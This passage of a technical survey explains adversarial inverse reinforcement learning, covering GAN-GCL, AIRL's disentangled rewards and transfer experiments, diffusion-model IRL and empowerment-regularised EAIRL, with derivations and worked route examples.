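Only log Z and the term in m depend on Z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/Z − E_μ[ exp(−c)/(Z²m) ] = 0, and hence Z = E_μ[ exp(−c)/m ].

This is the importance-sampling estimate inside L_cost, with the current model exp(−c)/Z as the rough density p̃. The discriminator therefore learns the partition function as a by-product of learning to classify.

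Next comes the gradient with respect to θ. In L_D, only E_p[c] and the term in m depend on the cost, and differentiating them gives

∇L_D = E_p[∇c] − E_μ[ (exp(−c)/(Zm)) ∇c ].

Differentiating L_cost while holding the weights 1/m fixed gives

∇L_cost = E_p[∇c] − E_μ[ (exp(−c)/m) ∇c ] / E_μ[ exp(−c)/m ].

The denominator is Z by the previous step, so the two gradients are identical. Both follow the update rule of maximum entropy IRL from 2008.

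For the generator, Finn and colleagues add together the two losses that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed:

L_G = E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[log q + c + log Z] = L_sampler(q) + log Z.

The expression inside the average is the negative of the log-odds. Because log Z is part of the discriminator and stays constant while the generator trains, the policy receives the same training signal as in guided cost learning, which favors low cost and high entropy.

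Researchers later named this form of IRL GAN-GCL. It performed poorly when the developers of AIRL first ran it in 2017.

### An example with three routes

Suppose expert couriers take the highway on 60% of trips, the back road on 30% and the village road on 10%. An untrained courier picks a route at random, so q is 1/3 and log q is −1.10 for each route. The best discriminator gives the following values.

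| Route | Expert p | D | Log-odds of D | Log-odds + log q | Exponential of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.6 | 0.643 | 0.59 | −0.51 | 0.6 |
| Back road | 0.3 | 0.474 | −0.11 | −1.20 | 0.3 |
| Village road | 0.1 | 0.231 | −1.20 | −2.30 | 0.1 |

Adding log q to the log-odds gives log p, which equals −c − log Z. With Z = 1, the three routes therefore have costs of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. Adding the same constant to all three costs would leave log p unchanged, because log Z would offset it. The data therefore determine only the differences between routes. The highway's reward is 0.69 higher than the back road's and 1.79 higher than the village road's.

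Once the courier has trained until q = p, the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, so D is 1/2 and the log-odds are 0 for every route. But log q is now −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, so the sums in the fifth column and the costs are unchanged. In GAIL the reward would now be log 2 for every route, whereas here an engineer could freeze the cost and train a new courier on it. The new courier would return to the 60/30/10 split if trained with the entropy bonus, but would always take the highway without it.

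The example recovers only one cost per route. The data do not determine how that cost divides among the route's roads, so the ambiguity from reward shaping remains.

### What the proof requires

The theorem requires a generator whose density can be computed. A policy has such a density, as do some generative models, such as those that produce a text or an image piece by piece with a known probability for each piece. The generators in the original GANs do not, so the theorem does not show that every GAN performs IRL. It also does not apply to GAIL as it stands, because GAIL's discriminator does not use the policy's density.

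A model with a computable density can also maximise the likelihood of the data directly, which for a policy is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues give a reason to prefer adversarial training when the model is too simple for the data. Suppose couriers pass a traffic island on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise, and a policy can only represent one steering angle with some Gaussian noise. Maximum likelihood centres the policy on the island to cover both routes. A generator that minimises cost minus entropy settles on one side, which loses variety but avoids the island. This requires a cost network flexible enough to represent both sides, which is usually easier to build than an equally flexible policy.

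The weights must stay fixed during differentiation. They contain the model's density, which depends on θ, so differentiating through them would add a term and break the match. Leaving that term out is legitimate because the weights only serve to estimate Z, and the true Z does not depend on them.

The estimate of Z is unbiased for every generator if the weights contain the expert's true density. Finn and colleagues say the GAN's estimate has this property, but the GAN uses the model's density instead, which matches the expert's only once the cost is right. Suppose the cost of all three routes is still zero, so that the true Z is 3, and the courier takes the highway, back road and village road with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The best constant for the discriminator then corresponds to a Z of about 3.37. The error vanishes as the cost approaches the correct one, so it does not affect the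 end point.

The simple formula also assumes deterministic dynamics. Finn and colleagues note in a footnote that, when outcomes are random, the transition probabilities do not depend on θ and cancel in every ratio, so the analysis stays largely the same. These probabilities do cancel, but the resulting model of the expert is the one that fails in Gleave and Toyer's shortcut example. In the causal version, the probability of each action depends on the expected value of the next state, and a single constant Z no longer accounts for this dependence.

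### Training energy-based models

The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to trajectories. If we replace τ with an image x and the cost with an energy E(x), the same adversarial training fits an energy-based model, with samples coming from a generator instead of a slow Markov chain. *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (Kim and Bengio, 2016) had already paired an energy function with a generator for this purpose. However, the density of that generator could not be computed, so its samples could not be given importance weights. Finn and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate of Z is biased until the generator samples correctly from the distribution defined by the energy function.

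Most image generators have the same limitation, which raises the question whether a discriminator can retain the energy without knowing q. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, begin with why an ordinary one cannot. If the discriminator still rated some images above others when the generator had matched the data, the generator would drift towards the higher-rated ones, since it has no other training signal. The match can last only if the ratings are flat. They therefore give the generator a second signal, a convex function K of its own distribution:

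max_c min_q { E_q[c(x)] − E_p[c(x)] + K(q) }.

Once the generator has converged, moving a little probability between images that occur in the data doesn't change its loss, so c(x) plus the derivative of K with respect to q(x) is the same for all of them. If K is the negative entropy, that derivative is log q(x) + 1. Since q = p at convergence, the cost is then −log p(x) plus a constant, which is the energy of the data. If K is constant, so is the cost. For images that never occur in the data, the theory gives only a lower bound on the cost.

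Adding the same K to a standard GAN does not work because the best discriminator depends only on the ratio p/q. It becomes flat whenever the generator matches the data, whatever else is in the generator's loss. The same conflict appears in Luo and colleagues' later result for GAIL, where an entropy bonus pulls the policy away from the expert. A learned cost can avoid becoming flat if the discriminator's formula contains q, as in GAN-GCL, or if the discriminator compares average costs and the generator has an entropy term.

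Without a density, the entropy has to be approximated, and Dai and colleagues tried two methods. One uses each sample's nearest neighbours to estimate the direction in which the density rises. The other trains an extra network to predict which noise produced an image, and uses its accuracy to bound the entropy from below. On two-dimensional test data, both versions and two baselines without an entropy term generated good samples, but the baselines' discriminators were flat wherever there were data. With two clusters holding 90% and 10% of the data, the nearest-neighbour version recovered the proportions, while the noise-prediction version rated the smaller cluster as more likely. However, only the noise-prediction version scaled to natural photographs.

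### Maximum entropy IRL for diffusion models

Diffusion models, which now produce many of the best synthetic images, start from pure noise and remove it in small steps. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024) treat each step as an action and the final image as the outcome. Standard training is then behavioural cloning, because the model learns to copy each step of a prescribed path between noise and data, often 1,000 steps long. Engineers use fewer steps to generate images faster, but the model then reaches states that were not in its training, and the images get worse.

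Their method, DxMI, uses a diffusion model as the generator in the entropy-regularised game. An energy network learns to give real images low energy and generated images high energy, while the diffusion model learns to produce low-energy images and keep the entropy of its output high. The partition function cancels from the objective. The density of a finished image is intractable because many noise paths could have led to it, so Yoon and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the loss that uses the entropy of each step. Each step adds Gaussian noise of known size, so its entropy has a simple formula. The bound also contains a penalty on large steps.

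They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images. A lower FID is better. For the column without regularisation, they trained the generator without the entropy term or the step-size penalty.

| Data and number of steps | Before DxMI | DxMI | DxMI without regularisation | Same type of model at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 35.85 | 3.19 | 3.77 | 3.21 (1,000 steps) |
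| ImageNet 64×64, 10 steps | 50.27 | 2.68 | 2.72 | 2.44 (79 evaluations) |
| ImageNet 64×64, 4 steps | 82.95 | 3.21 | 3.65 | 2.44 (79 evaluations) |

An earlier IRL method that used policy gradients scored 4.82 on CIFAR-10 from the same starting model. DxMI did less well on larger bedroom images, scoring 5.93 in four steps, while a competing method scored 5.22 in two. The theory explains only part of the gain. In the image experiments, the value function update used a fixed schedule instead of the derived cost of each step. Removing that schedule worsened the CIFAR-10 score to 5.18, more than removing the entropy term and the penalty did.

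The regularisation made a much larger difference to the learned energy. Yoon and colleagues used the energy to detect defects in a benchmark of photographed objects. Without the regularisation, the AUC, which is the chance that a defective object gets a higher energy than an intact one, fell from 97.0% to 67.9%. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the samples were also nearly as good without it, but the energy was much worse at telling data from noise. A generator that isn't rewarded for exploring produces only the images currently rated best, so the energy network gets no evidence about the rest. This suggests that in IRL, good imitation is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

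### When maximum likelihood and min-max IRL coincide

GAN-GCL inherits its objective from maximum likelihood, whereas GAIL starts from a min-max problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined in May 2026 when the two objectives agree. Their min-max problem is

min_r max_π { return of π + βH(π) − return of the expert },

where β is the weight of the entropy H, and their likelihood is that of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for r.

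With unlimited data, the two always select the same rewards. With a finite set of demonstrations, they are guaranteed to do so if the dynamics are deterministic. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every trajectory:

total reward − β Σ log π(a|s) = V(start) + Σ [ V(s′) − E[V(s′)] ],

where π is the soft-optimal policy, V its value function and V(start) the average value of a starting state. In the courier's deterministic world the last sum is zero. For the highway in the original example, with β = 1, the identity reads 2 − log 0.67 = 2.41, the soft value of the depot.

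When outcomes are random, the last sum measures luck. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. If four of five demonstrations happened to reach the better state, luck added an average of 0.6 per trip. Luck averages out over many trips, but in a small sample it makes the two objectives differ. Min-max IRL uses the states the expert reached, so it treats lucky outcomes as evidence about the reward, whereas likelihood scores only the actions. However, likelihood can be harder to optimize. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the min-max problem is convex, so an algorithm can reliably find its solution, but the likelihood problem is generally not convex when outcomes are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both tractable and statistically optimal in that case.

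The converse also holds. Behavioural cloning with any class of policies that have bounded densities is equivalent to min-max IRL with rewards of the form β log π. The courier example was a case of this, since the recovered cost was −log p.

For rewards with d features and n demonstrated trajectories, the paper proves that the squared error of the min-max estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for IRL typically shrank only as 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations now cut the guaranteed error to a quarter instead of a half. The rate applies to the reward's weights and to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, beyond the divergence that would remain with the best available reward. Errors in the weights count most in directions that strongly affect behaviour. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal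 for some reward in the class, the squared error in the weights is of order βd/n, and no estimator can beat this by more than logarithmic factors.

These guarantees apply to the exact solution of a convex problem. The adversarial methods use neural networks and alternate between two players, so the rates do not carry over to them. The guarantees also do not show that IRL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, since cloning achieves the same rate when d features describe the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, the choice between IRL and cloning depends on whether the expert's reward or policy is simpler to describe.

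## 2017: AIRL and rewards that survive a change of environment

Finn and colleagues put an explicit cost into the discriminator but published no experiments with it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) appears to be the first paper to test the resulting algorithm, GAN-GCL, which failed on three of four control tasks. In the paper's own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the discriminator classifies single steps instead of whole trajectories, which makes training practical. AIRL also splits the reward inside the discriminator into two parts, so that an engineer can discard the part that depends on the original environment and keep the rest.

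### From whole trajectories to single steps

Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, so a classifier of whole trajectories would have only 50 examples of expert behaviour to learn from. They found that such a classifier easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal. A classifier of single steps has more examples, because each recorded state-action pair counts as one.

Using whole trajectories also adds noise. GAN-GCL's log-odds contain −log q(τ), where log q(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions in the trajectory. If a policy draws one motor torque per step from a Gaussian distribution, the log-probability of each torque has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Over 1,000 independent steps, the standard deviation of the sum is about 22, so two equally typical trajectories can easily differ in probability by a factor of billions. These chance differences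 directly affect the log-odds and can push D close to 0 or 1, regardless of the quality of the behaviour.

AIRL therefore applies the same formula to one state and one action:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The learned function f takes the place of −c − log Z, so no separate partition function remains. As before, the learner already knows π(a|s), and training the discriminator changes only f. The log-odds are

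log [D/(1 − D)] = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

A current implementation, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* in the imitation library, computes exactly this difference. It stops with an error if the policy is not stochastic, because the formula uses the probability of each action.

The policy receives the log-odds, f − log π, as its reward. It therefore maximises its return under f plus an entropy bonus, as in GAN-GCL. The best policy for that objective is the soft-optimal policy for f. Unlike GAN-GCL, AIRL gives the policy feedback at every step.

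### The learned reward becomes an advantage

As in other generative adversarial networks, training can settle only when the policy matches the expert, and D is then 1/2 everywhere. Setting D to 1/2 in the formula gives exp f = π, and π is now the expert's policy. Hence

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

If the expert is soft-optimal, log π_E(a|s) is its advantage. For the soft-optimal courier, f takes these values:

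| Step | True reward | Expert's probability | Learned f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to junction | 0 | 0.76 | −0.28 |
| Back road | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| Highway | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Village road | 0 | 0.12 | −2.13 |

At the depot, f ranks the two choices in the opposite order to their true rewards. The drive to the junction has a true reward of 0, but its f value already reflects the highway that follows. Over a whole route, f adds up to the true total minus the depot's soft value of 2.41. The true totals of 2 for the highway route, 1 for the back road and 0 for the village road become −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. So f is a shaped version of the true reward, with the value function as the potential. A new courier trained on f in the same road network, with the entropy bonus, would reproduce the expert's choices.

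Before training has converged, f also depends on the learner. The best classifier of single steps compares occupancy measures, and solving for f gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)],

where ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) are how often the expert and the learner visit state s. The second term is positive in states that the expert visits more often than the learner, and it vanishes once the two visit every state equally often. In GAN-GCL the correct cost is the same whatever the learner does. AIRL gives up that property in exchange for less noise. With this f, the policy's reward is log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)), which is why *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes AIRL as minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancy measures.

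### How closely AIRL follows maximum entropy IRL

In maximum entropy IRL, the gradient is the average of ∇r over the expert's behaviour minus its average over the model's. The gradient of AIRL's discriminator has a similar form. Differentiating the negative of its loss gives

−∇L_D = E_E[(1 − D)∇f] − E_π[D ∇f],

where E_E and E_π add up the steps of the expert's and the policy's trajectories. If D is 1/2 at every step, this is exactly half the maximum entropy gradient, with f as the reward. The factor of one half only changes the step size.

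Fu and colleagues derive the match using importance weights, as Finn and colleagues had done for trajectories, but their argument requires a policy that is already soft-optimal for the current f. Gleave and Toyer list the conditions: the dynamics are deterministic, rewards are undiscounted, f is the soft advantage of some reward, and π is the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Then exp f = π, so D is 1/2.

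However, nothing forces f to be an advantage during training. Gleave and Toyer conclude that the result helps to explain why AIRL often works but does not prove that it converges. They add that researchers routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems, where even this result fails. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about convergence: the maximum-likelihood reward is a resting point for the discriminator once the algorithm has converged, if the policy can match the demonstrations perfectly.

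### Imitation without a change of environment

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and GAN-GCL on imitation alone. For each of four simulated tasks, they used TRPO to train an expert on the true reward, then gave each method 50 demonstrations from the expert without the reward. In this comparison, AIRL's reward could depend on both the state and the action. They averaged the scores over five runs.

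| Task | Random policy | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL each performed better on two tasks. Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible, and five runs are too few to rank the methods more finely. Ho and Ermon had motivated GAIL partly by the computation needed to learn a reward first. In these tasks, learning a reward alongside the policy did not make the imitation worse.

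GAN-GCL came close to the others only on Pendulum. It was no better than a random policy on Swimmer, and it closed about a third of the gap between random and expert performance on Ant and about a ninth on Half-Cheetah. Guided cost learning had succeeded on a real robot in 2016, but that system used extra penalties and a density model of the demonstrations, which Gleave and Toyer regard as necessary for it to work. AIRL needed fewer such additions.

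### Why an advantage transfers badly

When the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the learned function is

f(s,a) = r(s) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s),

where T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to. The dynamics of the source environment are thus part of the learned reward. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled, since it judges each action by what the best policy would do in the training environment.

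A change of environment causes trouble when it makes an action lead somewhere new. If a landslide closes the highway, the courier's remaining roads still lead to the same places, so f is still a shaped version of the true reward on those roads. The back road then scores −1.41 and the route through the village −2.41. The true rewards also differ by 1, so a courier retrained on f makes the right choice.

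Suppose an agent stands at a fork, where left leads to a goal with a reward of 1 and right to a dead end with a reward of 0. The soft-optimal expert goes left with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731, so AIRL learns f = log 0.731 = −0.313 for left and log 0.269 = −1.313 for right. An engineer then swaps what the two actions do, so left leads to the dead end.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Probability of going left | Probability of reaching the goal |
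|---|---|---|
| Learned f, attached to the actions | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| True reward, attached to the states | 0.269 | 0.731 |

The policy trained on f is still more likely to go left, because f has the same values as before. Without an entropy bonus, this policy never reaches the goal, while the policy trained on the other reward always does. The two rewards produce identical behaviour in the original environment, so no number of demonstrations from it would be enough to tell which one the learner had found.

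### Disentangled rewards

As the first step of their remedy, Fu and colleagues define a learned reward r′ as disentangled, with respect to a true reward r and a set of possible dynamics, if r′ and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. They use "optimal" in the soft sense, so the policies must agree on the action probabilities and not just on the best action. The definition is all-or-nothing, and they left to future work a version that measures how much performance a reward loses when the dynamics change.

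Their first theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state and have the same soft-optimal policy in the source environment. If that environment also satisfies a requirement called decomposability, the two rewards differ only by a constant, and the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.

The proof uses the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy must be related by shaping on every transition that can occur. For deterministic dynamics, this means that

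r′(s) = r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the next state s′, so Φ(s′) can't depend on it either. Every state that the agent can reach from s in one step must therefore have the same potential. If such equalities connect all the states, Φ is a constant c, and r′(s) = r(s) + (γ − 1)c.

The decomposability condition guarantees that the equalities connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. If u is linked to v and v to w, then u is also linked to w. An environment is decomposable if every pair of its states is linked.

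The condition fails in some very simple environments. Gleave and Toyer give the example of two states, A and B, where the agent always moves from one to the other. No state leads to both, so they are not linked. If the agent can also stay where it is, A leads to both states, which links them. Their second example is a checkerboard grid where every move goes to a neighbouring square. The agent can move only from white squares to black ones and vice versa, so squares of different colours are never linked. Adding a "stay" action solves this problem too.

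The grid also shows that, without decomposability, a state-only reward can fail in a new environment. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 10 from the true reward on every white square and adding 9 on every black square is shaping with a potential of 10 on white squares and 0 on black ones. The best policy therefore does not change, and the new reward still depends only on the state. A learner could recover this reward and imitate the expert perfectly. But if the target environment has a "stay" action, an agent trained on this reward can sit on a black square and collect an extra 9 at every step, which may be worth more than anything the true reward offers.

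Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as MuJoCo tasks and Atari games, are decomposable. They also prove the theorem only for deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are random, the same reasoning shows only that the average potential after each action must agree, which is a weaker constraint.

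The second theorem asserts the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues argue for it with another swap of actions. From a starting state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, both with a reward of 0. The only action in A returns to S with a reward of 1, and the only action in B returns to S with a reward of -1. Without discounting, the best policy is to cycle between S and A forever.

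An alternative reward gives +1 for action a, −1 for action b, and 0 for the return trips. It is the true reward shaped with a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S, so circling through A is still best. If the environment changes so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent trained on the alternative reward still chooses a. Each round, it gets +1 under the alternative reward but −1 under the true one.

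This example rules out rewards that depend on the action, but the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and for those it is too strong. Shaping based on the state the agent actually reaches leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics, so it produces rewards that are disentangled but not state-only. Later papers examine further gaps in both theorems.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

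AIRL cannot simply restrict f to the state. At the end of training f has to equal the advantage, which differs between actions. With a state-only f, the discriminator could not represent the expert's preferences at all. Fu and colleagues therefore built f from two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The first, g, is the reward. The second, h, serves as a potential, and it lets f tell actions apart by the states they lead to. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h. (The general form also allows a reward g(s,a), which Fu and colleagues used for the imitation tasks above.)

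The fork shows how the split works. With γ = 1 and h = 0 after the end of the episode, the expert's choices give four equations:

- at the fork, going left: g(fork) + h(goal) − h(fork) = −0.313
- at the fork, going right: g(fork) + h(dead end) − h(fork) = −1.313
- at the goal, where the only action ends the episode: g(goal) − h(goal) = 0
- at the dead end, likewise: g(dead end) − h(dead end) = 0

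Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h(goal) − h(dead end) = 1, and the last two then give g(goal) − g(dead end) = 1. This is the true difference in reward, now assigned to the places instead of the actions. A policy trained on g after the swap will reach the goal 73.1% of the time. The value of g at the fork is undetermined because no state leads to the fork, so nothing links its value to the others. This does no harm here because every episode starts at the fork.

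The general theorem claims that g recovers the true reward and h the soft value function, each up to a constant. It assumes a state-only true reward, deterministic and decomposable dynamics, and training that reaches the global optimum. At that optimum f equals the advantage:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Moving everything that depends on s to the left gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

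The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h takes the same value at every state that can follow s. As in the first theorem, the links between states then make V − h constant across the whole environment. Substituting this back shows that g − r is also constant.

Slightly earlier, Uchibe (2017) had arrived at a similar structure in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*. Uchibe trained a classifier to tell an expert's transitions from those of a baseline policy, and showed that its log-odds consist of part of the reward plus a difference of value functions. Fu and colleagues list this method among the closest to AIRL. The main difference is that it does not keep improving the policy while it learns the reward, a step they consider crucial.

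Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards limits the preferences it can represent. In the courier example, the highway and the village road both lead from the junction to the customer. With a state-only g, f has the same value for both roads, so AIRL could not represent the courier's preference for the highway unless an engineer redefined the states, for instance by making "on the highway" a state. State-only rewards also lowered AIRL's scores on two of the four imitation benchmarks, from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on Half-Cheetah and from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3 on Ant. Scores on the other two changed little.

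Random outcomes cause another problem. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f(s,a,s′) as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but Gleave and Toyer point out that there may be no function of s and s′ that equals the advantage. If one action reaches the goal 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, f has the same value whenever either succeeds, although the first action is far better.

The unknown constant in g can also matter, but only if episodes can vary in length. If the agent can end an episode early, adding a constant k to each step's reward favours long episodes when k is positive and short ones when k is negative. A suitable reward for the final, absorbing state could compensate, but Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL leaves this state out of its training data and cannot learn a reward for it.

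### The algorithm

AIRL starts with a set of expert trajectories and a newly initialised policy and discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Update g and h by logistic regression, so that D(s,a,s′) separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for each of the policy's steps.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

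The loop differs from GAIL's only in the formula for D, which contains π, and in the reward used in the third step. To test transfer, an engineer then freezes g and trains a new policy in the target environment with g as the only reward. The imitation library has a function for this purpose that removes the shaping term from the reward network and returns the rest.

Fu and colleagues used TRPO for the fourth step on the continuous tasks. As the policy improves, its samples no longer include bad behaviour, and the discriminator can stop giving such behaviour low scores. The final reward may then be accurate near the expert's behaviour but useless for training a new policy that starts with random actions. To reduce this problem, which the theory does not cover, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. They did the same for GAN-GCL.

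### The transfer experiments

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward in the environment where it was learned. On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine compare this to testing a model on its training data. They ran three transfer tests instead.

The first experiment used small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, and a shaped advantage when it learned a state-action reward. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward led to a policy only slightly better than choosing actions at random. This is the clearest evidence for the theory, because in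 problems this small one can compare the learned reward with the true one state by state and compute the soft-optimal policy directly.

In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, a wall forced it to go around on the left. In the target environment, the wall had moved, so the point had to go around on the right. The third test used a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. In the target environment, its two front legs were shorter and no longer worked. The scores for both tests are averages over five runs.

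| Method | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy used unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one, but the state-action reward did no better than GAIL's old policy. Fu and colleagues report that the state-action reward encouraged the point to take the original path, which the wall now blocked. The theory predicts this, because a reward attached to the action reinforces trying to move left whether or not a wall is in the way.

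The ant result is more mixed. Only the state-only reward produced forward movement. The original ant ran sideways, whereas the disabled one turned its body and then crawled with its two hind legs, a new gait that a copied policy could not have produced. Yet the disabled ant scored only 41% of what TRPO achieved with the true reward, so Fu and colleagues' description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" fits the maze better than the ant. Under the theorem's conditions, the learned reward equals the true reward up to a constant, so the shortfall means that at least one of those conditions failed or that the new policy's training went less well on the learned reward.

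Comparing GAIL with AIRL requires some care, because GAIL's policy received no further training in the target environment, while the AIRL policies learned there from scratch. GAN-GCL's rows are weak evidence about transfer, because GAN-GCL had not learned to imitate the expert even in the source environment. Fu and colleagues presume that it could learn disentangled rewards if its training worked. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in whether g can depend on the action. AIRL's reward term was linear in the continuous tasks, whereas the discriminators of GAIL and GAN-GCL were small neural networks. A linear reward is less able to overfit, which may have helped AIRL against GAN-GCL, but this cannot explain the gap between the two versions of AIRL.

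## 2018 to 2022: Adding empowerment to the reward and the policy

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant with disabled legs scored only 41% of what it could achieve with the true reward. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) attribute this to the lack of a penalty for large actions, such as high motor torques. The true reward for walking usually includes such a penalty, but a function of the state alone cannot express one. If a robot tenses two opposing motors so that its joints stay where they are, it reaches the same state as it would with both motors relaxed. A state-only reward therefore scores the two actions equally, although the first wastes energy and strains the hardware. When Qureshi and colleagues retrained an ant on AIRL's state-only reward, it moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

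A reward that depends on the action can include such a penalty, but it can also encode the dynamics of the training environment, which is why Fu and colleagues had restricted the reward to states. Qureshi and colleagues tried to learn an action-dependent reward that would still transfer to new environments. Their method, empowerment-regularised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (EAIRL), replaces AIRL's freely learned shaping function h with an estimate of empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next. EAIRL also uses this estimate to train the policy.

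### Measuring influence

Empowerment is a form of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an action a and the next state s′, it is

I(a; s′|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s′,s).

Here H(a|s) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the action before an observer sees the next state, and H(a|s′,s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the largest value that any distribution over actions, w(a|s), can achieve:

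Φ(s) = max_w I(a; s′|s).

Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions. In the open, each move leads to a different square. If the robot picks its moves uniformly at random, the uncertainty about its move is log 4 = 1.386 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Seeing the next square removes all of that uncertainty, so the robot's empowerment is 1.386. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave the robot where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is log 3 = 1.099. A robot locked in a cell stays put whatever it does, so its empowerment is log 1 = 0.

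In the corner, the robot reaches the maximum mutual information by choosing each free move with probability 1/3 and each blocked move with probability 1/6. If it chose all four moves equally often, it would stay put half of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.040. When outcomes are random, the number of reachable squares alone does not determine empowerment. On ice so slippery that the robot slides to a random neighbouring square whatever it does, its empowerment is 0 even though it can reach four squares.

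Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, measure empowerment over sequences of several actions. If the dynamics are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach by the end of the sequence. With sequences of five actions, they found that empowerment was highest in the middle of a single room and near the doors in a pair of connected rooms. An agent that always took the action with the highest expected empowerment built a wall to keep flowing lava out of its corridor, without any external reward. EAIRL measures empowerment over only one action, so its measure is a much weaker indicator of the agent's long-term prospects.

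### A lower bound that needs only samples

Computing the exact mutual information requires knowing the dynamics. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, also enumerates all states and action sequences, which is impossible for a walking robot. Mohamed and Rezende instead maximise a lower bound that an agent can estimate from its own experience.

The difficult quantity is p(a|s′,s), the true probability that action a produced the observed change from s to s′. The bound replaces it with an inverse model q(a|s′,s), a neural network that guesses the action from the states before and after it. Adding and subtracting log q gives

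I(a; s′|s) = H(w) + E[log p(a|s′,s)] = H(w) + E[log q(a|s′,s)] + E[log (p/q)].

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Leaving it out therefore gives

I(a; s′|s) ≥ H(w) + E[log q(a|s′,s)],

with equality when the inverse model is perfect. For the robot in the open, a perfect inverse model gives 1.386 + log 1 = 1.386. A poor one that assigns only 50% to the move the robot actually made gives 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693. Training the inverse model to predict recorded actions tightens the bound. The dynamics appear only inside the average, so transitions recorded in the environment are enough to estimate it.

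For a fixed inverse model, the best action distribution has a formula. Maximising the bound over w, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

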